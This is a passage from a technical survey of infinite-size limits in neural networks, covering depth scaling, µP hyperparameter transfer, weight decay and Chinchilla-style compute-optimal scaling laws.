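Here $b$ is the average effect of the blocks near $\tau$. With $s=1/\sqrt L$, the random parts are large enough to survive, and the limit is a stochastic differential equation:

$$dh = b\,d\tau + \sigma\,dB$$

The additional term is Brownian motion, the limit of a random walk with many small steps, and $\sigma$ sets its strength. The stream diffuses as it passes through the network, and training adds a drift.

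*Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan, 2024) describes the choice between the factors $1/L$ and $1/\sqrt L$ as a trade-off. With $1/L$, a very deep untrained network passes its input on almost unchanged, so its initial representation has less structure. In the paper's image experiments, deep networks with this factor learned more slowly at first, although their final features were similar to those of shallower ones. With $1/\sqrt L$, the random blocks shape the signal, but the weights inside each block stay frozen in the limit.

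That may seem odd, since the stream still learns features under both factors. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, explain it with a toy network one unit wide, whose blocks have two layers. Each block contributes $s\,vu\,h$, where $u$ and $v$ are its weights. If training changes both weights by $\delta$, the contribution changes by

$$s\,h\,(u\delta + v\delta + \delta^2)$$

A linear model of the block would give the first two terms but not $\delta^2$. If $u=v=1$ and, following the table, $\delta=1/\sqrt L$, the nonlinear term is 5% of the linear terms combined at 100 blocks and 0.5% at 10,000. With $s=1/L$, $\delta$ doesn't shrink, so the ratio is the same at every depth. As depth grows, each block therefore becomes lazy with respect to its own weights under $1/\sqrt L$, but not under $1/L$. Dey and colleagues call the $1/L$ scaling, together with matching rules for the optimizer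 and the normalization layers, CompleteP, because every layer keeps learning without becoming lazy in this sense.

### Which limit suits transformers?

Dey and colleagues trained transformers under both factors, and under plain µP, which adjusts for width but not for depth. They tuned the learning rate and the size of the initial weights on two-layer models, then used the same settings in models of up to 128 layers, each trained on 300 million tokens. The best settings stayed the same and the loss fell consistently with depth only under the $1/L$ factor.

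A larger test compared models of different shapes, with 75 million to 1.9 billion parameters, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The table shows results for the largest size. A negative saving means the model needed more compute than a µP model to reach the same loss.

| Shape | | µP | $1/\sqrt L$ | $1/L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, width 1,984 | Loss | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 |
| | Compute saved | – | −19.6% | 11.8% |
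| 179 layers, width 832 | Loss | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 |
| | Compute saved | – | −23.7% | 34.4% |

The $1/L$ factor also makes deep, narrow models more competitive. With it, a model of this size came within 1% of the best loss when its width was only 12 times its depth, whereas with µP the ratio had to be about 39. Kaplan and colleagues found a best ratio of around 100, but Dey and colleagues argue that such studies put deeper models at a disadvantage by training them with unsuitable settings.

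All the models used settings tuned at two layers, so the savings reflect both how well each scaling works at its best and how well settings transfer under it. Dey and colleagues attribute µP's growing disadvantage with depth to settings that no longer fit. Retuning the learning rate at 179 layers would probably narrow the gap. For developers who cannot retune at that depth, transfer is the main attraction.

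The evidence on $1/\sqrt L$ is also less uniform than the table suggests. In a 125-layer model with 300 million parameters, trained on 200 tokens per parameter, $1/\sqrt L$ did very slightly better than µP (2.534 against 2.537), though $1/L$ again did best, at 2.497. Even a good factor doesn't guarantee that depth will help. When Bordelon and colleagues trained small language models with the $1/L$ factor, adding layers brought little or no improvement.

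Dey and colleagues report that Yang and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion, that $1/\sqrt L$ works best in practice and that no factor gives true transfer across depth. The disagreement may come partly from the kind of block studied, because much of the theory behind $1/\sqrt L$ uses blocks with one layer of weights. The output of such a block is linear in its weights at any depth, so the laziness argument doesn't apply. Transformer blocks have more than one layer, which favours $1/L$, but the experiments stop at 1.9 billion parameters. Simon and colleagues, writing after Dey and colleagues, still consider it unclear which limit is more important to study.

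### What the theorems cover

Three recent theorems describe deep residual networks during training. *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* (Chaintron, Chizat and Maass, 2026) covers the $1/L$ factor, while *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (Yao, Wu and Gao, 2025) and a theorem by Zhang and Hayou cover $1/\sqrt L$. All three hold the number of training steps fixed while the network grows.

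| | Chaintron and colleagues | Yao and colleagues | Zhang and Hayou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Two layers, smooth nonlinearity | One layer, nonlinear | One layer, linear |
| Training | Clipped gradient descent | One example per step | Clipped gradient descent |
| Route to the limit | Width and depth together, within limits on shape | Width first, then depth | Any |

Chaintron and colleagues distinguish the width of the stream, $n$, from the number of hidden units inside a block, $m$. They prove that, with high probability, the difference between the network and its limit is at most a constant times

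$$\frac1L + \sqrt{\frac{n}{Lm}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

For a network with 80 blocks, a stream of width 8,192 and four times as many hidden units per block, the terms are 1.3%, 5.6% and 1.1%. The constant is unknown, and its bound grows faster than exponentially with the number of steps, so these terms don't estimate the real error. The formula is more useful for showing how slowly networks approach the limit. Even with the best shape, the error bound falls as the number of parameters to the power −1/6, so making it ten times smaller takes a million times as many parameters.

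In small experiments with 15 training steps, the error in the stream followed the formula closely, but the error in the network's output fell faster. Chaintron and colleagues conjecture that, for the output, the middle term should be $n/(Lm)$, without the square root. If so, width should grow as the square of depth for the most efficient shape, so a network twice as deep would be four times as wide. This fits the common practice of increasing width faster than depth.

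The proof requires $m$ to grow at least in proportion to $n$. Chaintron and colleagues suspect that a weaker condition is enough, with $n/(Lm)$ going to zero. In their experiments, keeping that ratio fixed leads to a different limit, so the limit can still depend on how $n$, $L$ and $m$ grow relative to one another.

Yao and colleagues deal with the correlation between the forward signal and the backward gradient, which arises because both pass through the same weights. Before training, the effect of this correlation disappears as the width grows, but after a single step, part of it survives even at infinite width. In a network of $L$ blocks, each block adds about $1/L^2$ to this remaining effect, compared with $1/L$ for the ordinary effect of training. The total is therefore about $1/L$, which disappears as the depth grows. The limit is a pair of stochastic equations, one for the forward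 signal and one for the backward signal, driven by independent noise.

This theorem assumes that the limiting equations have a solution and that the signals from different training steps never become exact linear combinations of one another. Yao and colleagues measured four-layer networks and found that the second assumption held, though only narrowly at the smallest width, 512.

Zhang and Hayou need neither assumption, but their network is linear. Their proof has to handle blocks whose weights depend on each other after one gradient step, whereas earlier proofs relied on independent blocks. They also show that without clipping, the limits still commute in a weaker sense, in which large errors only have to become increasingly unlikely. In their experiments, networks with each of five nonlinear activation functions also approached a common output along five ratios of width to depth. Those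 runs lasted only ten steps, so they are encouraging but provide little evidence about long training.

A transformer's feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, are the part closest to what Chaintron and colleagues cover, because they have two layers. The researchers' method also extends to attention if the heads have a bounded size. But the theorem omits normalization layers, and none of the three covers Adam. CompleteP gives rules for both normalization and Adam, but these come from scaling arguments rather than a convergence proof.

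### Attention heads and experts

Attention layers have their own infinite-size limits. Each layer consists of several heads, and each head scores every pair of tokens by taking the inner product of two vectors. The scores determine how information passes between the tokens. A wider transformer can have more heads, larger heads (longer vectors) or both.

Bordelon and colleagues calculate, with dynamical mean-field theory, that ever larger attention heads trained by stochastic gradient descent have a stable limit only if the attention scores are inner products divided by the head size, rather than by its square root as is usual. In this limit, random differences between heads average out and all the heads learn the same thing, so the layer behaves as if it had one head. This effect appeared in transformers trained on images, where the variance between heads fell in proportion to one over the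 square of the head size.

With the usual square-root scaling, the attention heads stayed different from one another. In small language models trained with Adam, making the heads larger also helped considerably more with this scaling, even though it has no stable theoretical limit. This is a reason not to choose a scaling only because its infinite limit is stable.

If the number of heads grows while their size stays fixed, the heads remain different from one another. Each follows its own random course, and only their average effect on the stream becomes predictable. This is closer to the models Dey and colleagues built, which all had heads of size 64.

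If head size and depth both go to infinity with the $1/\sqrt L$ factor, and attention scores are divided by the head size, the scores start at zero and stay there because the weights in each block are frozen. Attention then only averages over tokens. With $1/L$, the weights can move, so attention can still learn which tokens matter.

Mixture-of-experts layers add the number of experts, their size and the share of them active on each token. Simon and colleagues point to work by Malaśnicki and colleagues (2025) and Jiang and colleagues (2026) on these directions. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) uses dynamical mean-field theory to derive a limit in which the number and size of the experts grow along with the stream's width, while depth either stays fixed or grows too. The derivation introduces two ratios:

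$$\frac{\text{experts}}{\text{width}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\text{width}}{\text{experts}\times\text{expert size}\times\text{depth}}$$

The number of experts times their size is the total number of hidden units in a layer, so the ratio on the right corresponds to the $n/(Lm)$ of Chaintron and colleagues. This ratio falls by a factor of 2.25 from DeepSeek-V3 to the larger DeepSeek-V4 model because the experts grew in both number and size. But the stream's width didn't change, so this growth doesn't follow the path that the limit describes.

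## How closely do networks of real size follow the infinite-size limit?

The convergence theorems for deep networks contain unknown constants, so we need experiments to measure how close a real network is to its limit. Most of these experiments compare networks that differ only in width, because width is the easiest dimension to vary while everything else stays the same.

### The Discretization Hypothesis

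Many theorists believe that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis, after the way computers solve equations for continuous processes, such as heat flow, by dividing space into a grid and time into short steps. A finer grid reduces the error but takes more computation. If the hypothesis is right, larger networks do better because they approximate the same infinite network more closely.

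Nobody has made the hypothesis precise or proved it, but Simon and colleagues say it would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size that cannot be achieved any other way. The requirement that nothing else can achieve the benefit is hard to meet. For example, large gradient steps steer training toward flatter regions of the loss, which sometimes improves generalization, and plain gradient flow lacks this effect. But Simon and colleagues cite work by Cohen and colleagues (2025) in which gradient flow with an added penalty on curvature closely reproduced full-batch training of realistic networks, so a continuous process can have the same benefit.

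Attention heads are another possible counterexample. In one limit, where heads grow ever larger, they all learn the same thing, so a network with small heads has an advantage over that limit. But a network with ever more heads of a fixed size keeps the advantage, so the hypothesis can still hold for a different limit. This freedom to choose the limit makes the hypothesis hard to refute, and it has little content until someone specifies which infinite network a real one is supposed to approximate.

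### The same network at different widths

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) directly tested the feature-learning limit in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They trained networks of many widths under µP, mainly on fresh data, and looked for the width beyond which the loss curves nearly coincide.

| Data | Network | Length of training | Width needed |
|---|---|---|---|
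| CIFAR-5m, 5 million small images | ResNet-18, a residual convolutional network | One pass | About 128 |
| ImageNet, about a million photographs | ResNet-18 | Four passes, with random changes to the images | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103, text from Wikipedia | Transformer with four layers | One pass | About 4,000 |

All these widths are within the range that developers use. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has a width of 12,288.

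Similar losses alone would be weak evidence, since two networks can make different mistakes and still have the same average loss. Vyas and colleagues therefore also compared the scores that networks of different widths gave to the correct answer on individual test examples. As width grew, these scores moved closer to those of the widest network in each experiment, which stood in for an infinitely wide network that nobody can train. The differences between successive widths also shrank.

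The internal signals were also similar across large widths. Before training, the inputs to the neurons in a layer follow a bell curve, as theory predicts. In the image networks, training changed the shape of this distribution, and the new shape was nearly the same at every large width. In the transformers, the patterns of attention between tokens became almost identical. On CIFAR-5m, even the small jumps in the loss from one batch to the next matched early in training.

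This agreement depends on the scaling. With the lazy scaling, networks approached their limit more slowly, and wider ones learned less well, as in the similar experiment that Atanasov and colleagues report. So the experiments support the feature-learning limit, not infinite-width theory in general.

### Where the agreement ends

On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, networks of different widths had the same loss at first, but the narrower ones later had higher loss. The wider a network was, the longer its loss matched that of the widest. The same happened with transformers trained on 2.5 billion tokens of C4, a collection of web text. The width needed to follow the limit therefore increases with the length of training and the difficulty of the task.

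This is a serious restriction for large language models. DeepSeek-V3 trained on nearly 6,000 times as many tokens as the transformers in the C4 experiment. Nothing in these results suggests that its loss at the end of training was close to the infinite-width value. Vyas and colleagues themselves say that their findings concern growing width at a fixed training time, and that they make no claim about limits in which both grow together. (In a scaling collapse, by contrast, loss curves from models of different sizes coincide only after each is rescaled.)

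Late in training, the loss still depended on width in a regular way. For a network of width $n$, it closely followed

$$L(n) = L_\infty + C\,n^{-\beta}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the estimated loss at infinite width for the same amount of training. Vyas and colleagues take the good fit as evidence that a limit exists, because differences between successive widths could in principle keep shrinking while the loss never settled. That is reasonable, although a curve fitted to a limited range of widths can't prove it.

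Calculations that start from the infinite network and add small corrections predict an exponent of $\beta = 1$, so doubling the width should halve the remaining gap. The fitted exponents differed between tasks and were well away from 1. The limit may still exist, but these calculations don't describe how networks approach it late in training.

### What averaging several networks removes

A finite network differs from the infinite one in two ways. Its predictions depend on the random seed that sets its initial weights, and this variance makes its loss worse on average. Its average prediction over many seeds also differs from that of the infinite network, and Vyas and colleagues call the resulting gap in loss the bias of narrower width. Averaging the outputs of $E$ networks with different seeds (an ensemble) divides the variance by about $E$ but leaves the bias unchanged:

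$$L_{n,E} \approx L_\infty + \text{bias}(n) + \frac{\text{variance}(n)}{E}$$

Suppose the infinite network has a loss of 1.00, and at some width the bias is 0.08 and the variance 0.04. A single network of that width then has a loss of 1.12. Averaging four networks lowers the loss to 1.09, but it stays above 1.08 however many are averaged.

In the experiments with fresh data, averaging helped narrow networks somewhat, but the bias was much larger than the variance, especially on harder tasks. A single wide network did better than a large ensemble of narrow ones. If chance differences between seeds were the main problem with small networks, averaging would have closed most of the gap. (A low variance on ordinary test examples also doesn't rule out differences between seeds on other kinds of input.)

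Vyas and colleagues looked for the source of the bias in small lazy networks, where the neural tangent kernel determines how fast each error pattern shrinks. The kernel's eigenvalues, which set these speeds, were nearly the same at every width, but more of the target lay along the slow patterns in narrower networks. Suppose there are two patterns, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, and the slow one accounts for 10% of the initial squared error in a wide network and 20% in a narrow one. By time 5, the fast part has almost disappeared and the slow part has hardly changed, so the wide network still has about 9% of its initial loss and the narrow one about 18%. Averaging over seeds doesn't remove the narrow networks' disadvantage, because it is systematic. Kernels taken from the trained CIFAR-5m networks showed a similar but smaller effect.

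Networks of different widths agreed less consistently when they were trained with repeated passes over a fixed data set. On a set of 200,000 images, the test losses of wide networks agreed, but their training losses still differed even at the largest widths. In another experiment, half of the labels in a set of 50,000 images were noisy, and some ensembles of narrow networks did better on test images than ensembles of wider ones.

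That last result comes closest in these experiments to showing a benefit of finite size. It probably doesn't refute the Discretization Hypothesis, because it arose only when networks overfitted noisy labels, and training the wide networks for less time might help them just as much. Vyas and colleagues suspect that such exceptions occur only when networks train on the same data more than once.

### Tuning a small model for a large one

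Hyperparameter transfer is a more practical test of the limit. If the loss at each learning rate converges as width grows, the best learning rate should converge too.

This works only if the scaling is right, as a simple example in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) shows. Suppose we add $n$ independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, multiply the sum by $c$, and choose $c$ to minimize some function of the result. The sum has a typical size of $\sqrt n$, so the best $c$ shrinks as $n$ grows. But if we write $c = \alpha/\sqrt n$, the best $\alpha$ approaches a constant. If that constant is 0.5, the best $c$ is about 0.05 for a hundred numbers and 0.005 for ten thousand. µP is meant to scale learning rates and initial weights so that their best settings also approach constants as the network gets wider.

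In that paper, Greg Yang, Edward Hu and their co-authors tested the idea on fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10. Between widths 256 and 8,192, the best learning rate changed about tenfold with the standard scaling but stayed the same under µP.

They then tuned a model with 13 million parameters and used its settings for BERT-large, a language model with 350 million. The tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 with the published settings of an existing, well-tuned version. Copying the small model's settings without µP made training diverge.

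Their largest experiment used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They reduced its width from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million parameters, and tuned this small model using 7% as much compute as the full training run. With the settings found on the small model, the large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a new run with the original settings.

The paper acknowledges that this comparison is imperfect. The µP run used a different form of attention by mistake, and it used higher numerical precision because it often diverged at the other run's lower precision. It did better on most evaluations but worse on LAMBADA when the prompt included several worked examples. Nobody tuned the large model directly, so the experiment shows that the transferred settings were good but not that they were the best.

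### Why transfer works at small widths

As width grows, the best learning rate settles at a much smaller width than the function the network learns. *Tensor Programs V* calls this a theoretical puzzle. A model of width 256 has a much higher loss than one of width 4,096, so the function it learns can't be close to the infinite-width limit.

A made-up loss curve shows how this can happen. Let $x$ be the logarithm of the learning rate, measured from its best value at infinite width, and suppose that

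$$L_n(x) = 2 + x^2 + \frac{8}{\sqrt n}\,(1 + 0.1x)$$

The best $x$ is $-0.4/\sqrt n$, or −0.025 at width 256 and −0.006 at width 4,096. Increasing the width from 256 to 4,096 lowers the best loss by about 0.37, but using the small network's learning rate in the large one raises the loss by only 0.0004. This increase is small because the part of the loss that changes with width hardly depends on the learning rate, and because a small error in the learning rate near the minimum has an even smaller effect on the loss.

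Ghosh and colleagues propose an explanation of this kind in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025). They split the loss into a part from a limited number of leading components and a residual. They conjecture that the leading part changes little with width and that the residual depends little on the learning rate. Both properties held approximately in an experiment with µP, and the best learning rate at width 128 was essentially the best at larger widths too. Transfer can therefore succeed while the residual, and so the total loss, is still far from its limit.

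There is also some theory for simple cases. In *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025), Hayou proves for deep linear networks that the best learning rate approaches a positive constant as width grows. According to *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), the proof keeps the input and output layers at their initial values and gives a rate of convergence only for the first training step. For later steps, it also assumes that there is a single best learning rate. There is still no general proof, and small effects of finite width can build up over a long training run.

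Even if the best learning rate were proven to converge in general, it may converge too slowly to be useful at realistic widths, as *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) points out. The paper studies learning-rate transfer when width and training time grow together, which is closer to what developers do.

### How much is due to weight decay?

Most language models train with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) argue that weight decay is responsible for most of the learning-rate transfer usually credited to µP.

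In the usual form of AdamW, each step multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient. Gradient updates make the weights grow and decay shrinks them, so their size eventually stops changing. From then on, the size of each update relative to the weights is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$.

When a network becomes 16 times as wide, µP divides the learning rate $\eta$ of its hidden layers by 16. The designer can keep the weight-decay coefficient $\lambda$ the same (standard decay) or multiply it by 16 to keep $\eta\lambda$ constant (independent decay). The table compares the wide network with the narrow one.

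| | Standard decay | Independent decay |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Decay coefficient | Same | 16 times as large |
| Relative update at the start | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Relative update later | 1/4 | Same |

µP theory calls for relative updates a quarter of the size throughout training, which is what standard decay provides. But several research groups had found that learning rates transfer well only with independent decay. Kosson and colleagues confirmed this with language models of up to a billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens.

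Kosson and colleagues explain this by how well updates line up with a layer's inputs. µP assumes that updates line up much better than the weights do, and that this advantage grows with width, so a wider layer needs smaller updates relative to its weights to change its output by the same proportion. They found that the advantage soon disappears at every width, after which wide and narrow layers need relative updates of the same size.

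The size of the batch is one reason µP's assumption stops holding later in training. An update adds up contributions from all $B$ tokens in the batch. A token's own contribution lines up perfectly with its input, while each of the others is weaker by a factor of about $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the width. If the contributions are unrelated, the others together amount to about $\sqrt{B/n}$ times the token's own. In these experiments, $B$ was 1,048,576, so at a width of 2,048 this ratio is about 23. Early in training the contributions are strongly related, so the assumption holds.

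If the width $n$ goes to infinity while the batch size $B$ stays fixed, $\sqrt{B/n}$ goes to zero and the assumption is safe. But real runs use batches much larger than their width, so the usual fixed-batch limit is the wrong one for them, even though both quantities are large.

On this account, µP helps mainly by shrinking updates early in training, as a longer warmup does (warmup is the period when the learning rate rises from a low value). Kosson and colleagues obtained good transfer without µP's scaling by adding an exponential warmup, but a longer linear warmup was not enough. They tested only AdamW. They still consider µP with independent decay a sound method.

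Successful learning-rate transfer is therefore weaker evidence for the infinite-width theory than it first seemed. µP is designed to make features change at the same relative rate at every width, and this does appear to make learning rates transfer. But for most of a long training run, the theory's scaling rule doesn't keep those rates equal on its own.

### Fitting the learning rate instead

µP is nevertheless common in practice. Kosson and colleagues list several openly documented language models that use variants of it, including Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM and Cohere's Command A, and they suspect that some commercial models use similar methods.

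Another approach is to measure the best learning rate in a series of smaller runs and extrapolate, as scaling laws do for the loss. This doesn't rely on infinite-width theory, and it can account for the amount of data, which µP's width rules don't cover. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) measures how the best rate depends on model size and data size, and adapts µP-based transfer to mixture-of-experts models.

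The simplest extrapolation assumes that the best learning rate follows a straight line on a log-log plot. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) finds that at large scale the best rate is higher than this line predicts. Extrapolating only in the amount of data worked much better. Training with the predicted rate took about 2% more compute than training with the true best rate, and finding the predicted rate took less than a fifth of the compute of a full-size search.

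### Do separately trained models converge on the same representations?

Vyas and colleagues compared networks that had the same architecture and data. The infinite-width limit predicts that such networks will have similar internal signals, because the kernels that describe a layer don't depend on the random seed. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the much broader Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which states that models with different architectures, training data and objectives represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they get larger and better.

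The evidence that Simon and colleagues describe as most striking comes from comparing language and vision models. Language models that performed better had internal representations more like those of vision models, and the resemblance was greater for larger models. Infinite-width theory doesn't explain this, because in the feature-learning limit the kernels depend on the data and the task. The resemblance more likely comes from structure that text and images share because they describe the same things.

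One way to compare a vision model with a language model is to give photographs to the first and their captions to the second. For each model, we compute how similar its internal signals are for every pair of items, then measure how well the two tables of similarities match. Centered kernel alignment, which Vyas and colleagues also used, is a common score for this, and a perfect match scores 1.

Such a score can be high even when two models have nothing in common. Suppose that each assigns $d$ independent random numbers to each of $m$ items. Every item is then similar to itself and nearly unrelated to the others in both tables, so the tables match to some extent. The alignment score comes out at roughly

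$$\frac{d}{d+m}$$

With 1,000 items, the similarity score between unrelated representations is about 0.5 for representations of size 1,000 and 0.8 for size 4,000. Larger models would thus appear to converge even if they had learned nothing. A careful comparison has to correct for this, for example by subtracting this baseline score.

Simon and colleagues report that Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the choice of similarity measure. Other measures check whether each item has the same nearest neighbours in both models, or whether part of one network still works when connected to part of another. These capture different aspects of a representation, and Klabunde and colleagues (2025), among others, study which measure suits which purpose. Simon and colleagues see a general trend toward similarity, but consider it an open question how far the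 trend goes and in which settings it occurs.

Comparing networks by their outputs avoids having to choose a measure for comparing their internal signals. Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this with diffusion models, which turn random noise into images. Models with quite different architectures, including a transformer, produced nearly identical images from the same noise. This is strong evidence that different networks can learn almost the same function, at least when they train on the same task.

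## How does the loss fall when model, data and compute grow together?

A developer with more compute usually increases both the size of the model and the amount of data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described the result with a formula that has since become standard:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ and $D$ are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and the other five numbers come from fitting the formula to the final losses of many training runs. The $N$ term is the loss due to the model's limited size and the $D$ term is the loss due to limited data, and together they make up the reducible loss. The constant $E$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with infinitely many parameters and tokens. The formula treats every token as new, so it doesn't cover repeated data.

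In this formula, the loss approaches $E$ when $N$ and $D$ go to infinity one after the other, in either order. This result depends on the assumption that the two terms add. *ArchSpace* (2026) fits an extended version with an additional exponent that couples the terms, and they add only when this exponent equals 1.

### Dividing a compute budget

Since compute is about $6ND$, a fixed budget $C$ forces a choice between parameters and tokens. Suppose a developer makes the model 1% larger and uses 1% fewer tokens. The model term then falls by about $\alpha$ percent and the data term rises by about $\beta$ percent. At the best division, these two changes cancel:

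$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Combining this with $C = 6ND$ gives

$$N^{*} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)},\qquad D^{*} = \frac1G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)},\qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, parameters and tokens should both grow as the square root of compute, so the number of tokens per parameter stays constant. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, data should grow faster than the model. When compute is split this way, the reducible loss falls as $C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$.

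### Why two studies gave different advice

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows with compute $C$ roughly as $C^{0.73}$. With ten times more compute, a developer should therefore train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times more data. Developers followed this result and trained very large models on relatively little text. DeepMind trained Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, or about one token per parameter.

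Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about as much compute as Gopher and did better on a wide range of evaluations. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that replications have found similar ratios.

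Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan and colleagues had gone wrong by not matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* reproduced the 2020 result, corrected its procedure, and traced the difference to three other causes. Kaplan and colleagues had left the network's last layer out of the compute count, used a warmup that was too long for small models, and not adjusted the optimizer's settings to model size. With these corrected, the results agreed closely with those of Hoffmann and colleagues, even without careful learning-rate decay.

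Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the discrepancy to a related choice: leaving the parameters that turn tokens into lists of numbers and back out of the parameter count. These parameters make up a large share of a small model, and that share shrinks as models grow. Mistakes that mainly affect small models are especially harmful in this kind of study because they change the slope of the fitted line, so the error grows the further the line is extrapolated.

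### The formula at 70 billion parameters

Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $\alpha = 0.34$, $B = 410.7$ and $\beta = 0.28$. For Chinchilla, with $N = 7\times10^{10}$ and $D = 1.4\times10^{12}$, they give

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{4868} + \frac{410.7}{2517} = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94$$

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data behind this fit from a published figure and found that these constants fit the data poorly. Their own fit gives $E = 1.817$, $A = 482.0$, $\alpha = 0.348$, $B = 2085.4$ and $\beta = 0.366$.

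| | Original constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Infinitely many parameters, same data | 1.85 | 1.89 |
| Infinite data, same model | 1.77 | 1.90 |
| Both infinite | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Best division of the same compute | 32 billion parameters, 3.0 trillion tokens | 73 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens |

The losses predicted by the two fits differ by 0.04 for Chinchilla and by 0.13 in the limit of unlimited model size and data. With the original constants, limited data adds twice as much to Chinchilla's loss as limited model size does, while with the refitted constants the two add about the same amount. Under the refit, the best division of compute between model size and data is almost exactly the one Hoffmann and colleagues chose, whereas under their own published constants the best model is less than half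 as large.

Part of the trouble is rounding. If the exponent $\beta$ were 0.284, which also rounds to 0.28, the original data term would be 0.146 instead of 0.163. Another part is that the loss changes very little near the best division. With the original constants, moving from Chinchilla's division to the recommended 32 billion parameters would lower the loss by only 0.007. Small errors in measured losses can therefore move the estimated optimum a long way, though missing the true optimum by a factor of two raises the loss only slightly.

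The refitted constants imply that halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute. For Chinchilla, this would take about $2.9\times10^{25}$ operations, slightly less than Llama 3.1 405B used, and would lower the total loss from 1.97 to 1.90. With the original constants, the factor is 91.

### Why the irreducible loss is hard to pin down

All the measurements come from finite models, so $E$ depends on how the curve continues after the last one. A made-up example shows how little the data may constrain it. Let $x$ be compute relative to the smallest run, and compare

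$$1.7 + x^{-0.15}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.5 + 1.191\,x^{-0.113}$$

For $x$ between 1 and 1,000, these differ by at most about 0.011, which could easily be mistaken for noise. Their limits differ by 0.2, but even at $x = 1{,}000{,}000$, a thousand times the compute of the largest run in the fit, they are only 0.08 apart.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training recipe that scaled predictably over four orders of magnitude of compute and a final model that matched its predicted performance. This is good evidence for the curve over the range it covered, but little evidence about the floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats scaling laws as local empirical models, partly because different ranges can have different slopes.

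The value of $E$ also depends on the text and on how it is cut into tokens, so language has no single irreducible loss. The final loss of about 1.7 in the Instella-MoE run is lower than the refitted floor of 1.82, but this doesn't show that the refit is wrong, because the two runs predicted different tokens from different texts.

The fitting method matters too. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of scaling-law studies, found that papers differ in the form of the equation, the training setup and the fitting procedure, and that each can change the conclusions. *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?* (2026), which studies models of the forces between atoms, fits the logarithm of the error rather than the error itself, so that the poor results of runs with little data don't dominate the curve.

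Bias can remain even without noise. In a popular method, one of three that Hoffmann and colleagues used, researchers train models of several sizes with the same compute, fit a parabola to the loss as a function of the logarithm of the size, and take its lowest point as the best size. But under the formula, the true curve is the sum of a falling and a rising exponential. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, one side of the curve is steeper than the other, and a parabola can't reproduce that asymmetry.

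Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that this biases the estimated optimum even on perfect synthetic data. On published data for Llama 3, the bias makes the estimated optimal parameter count too low, an error they put at 6.5% of the training budget, or about $1.4 million.

### Whole loss curves

A scaling law for final losses describes only the end of each run's loss curve. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied entire curves in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters, all with three blocks and widths between 768 and 2,048. One set of models learned to predict small images piece by piece, and another the next move in records of chess games. All used µP, and each trained for its estimated compute-optimal number of tokens.

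Larger models train longer and reach lower losses, so the raw curves look quite different. Qiu and colleagues rescaled both axes. On the horizontal axis, $x$ is the fraction of training completed. On the vertical axis, they subtracted the estimated irreducible loss and divided by the reducible loss at the end of the same run:

$$\ell(x) = \frac{L(x) - E}{L(1) - E}$$

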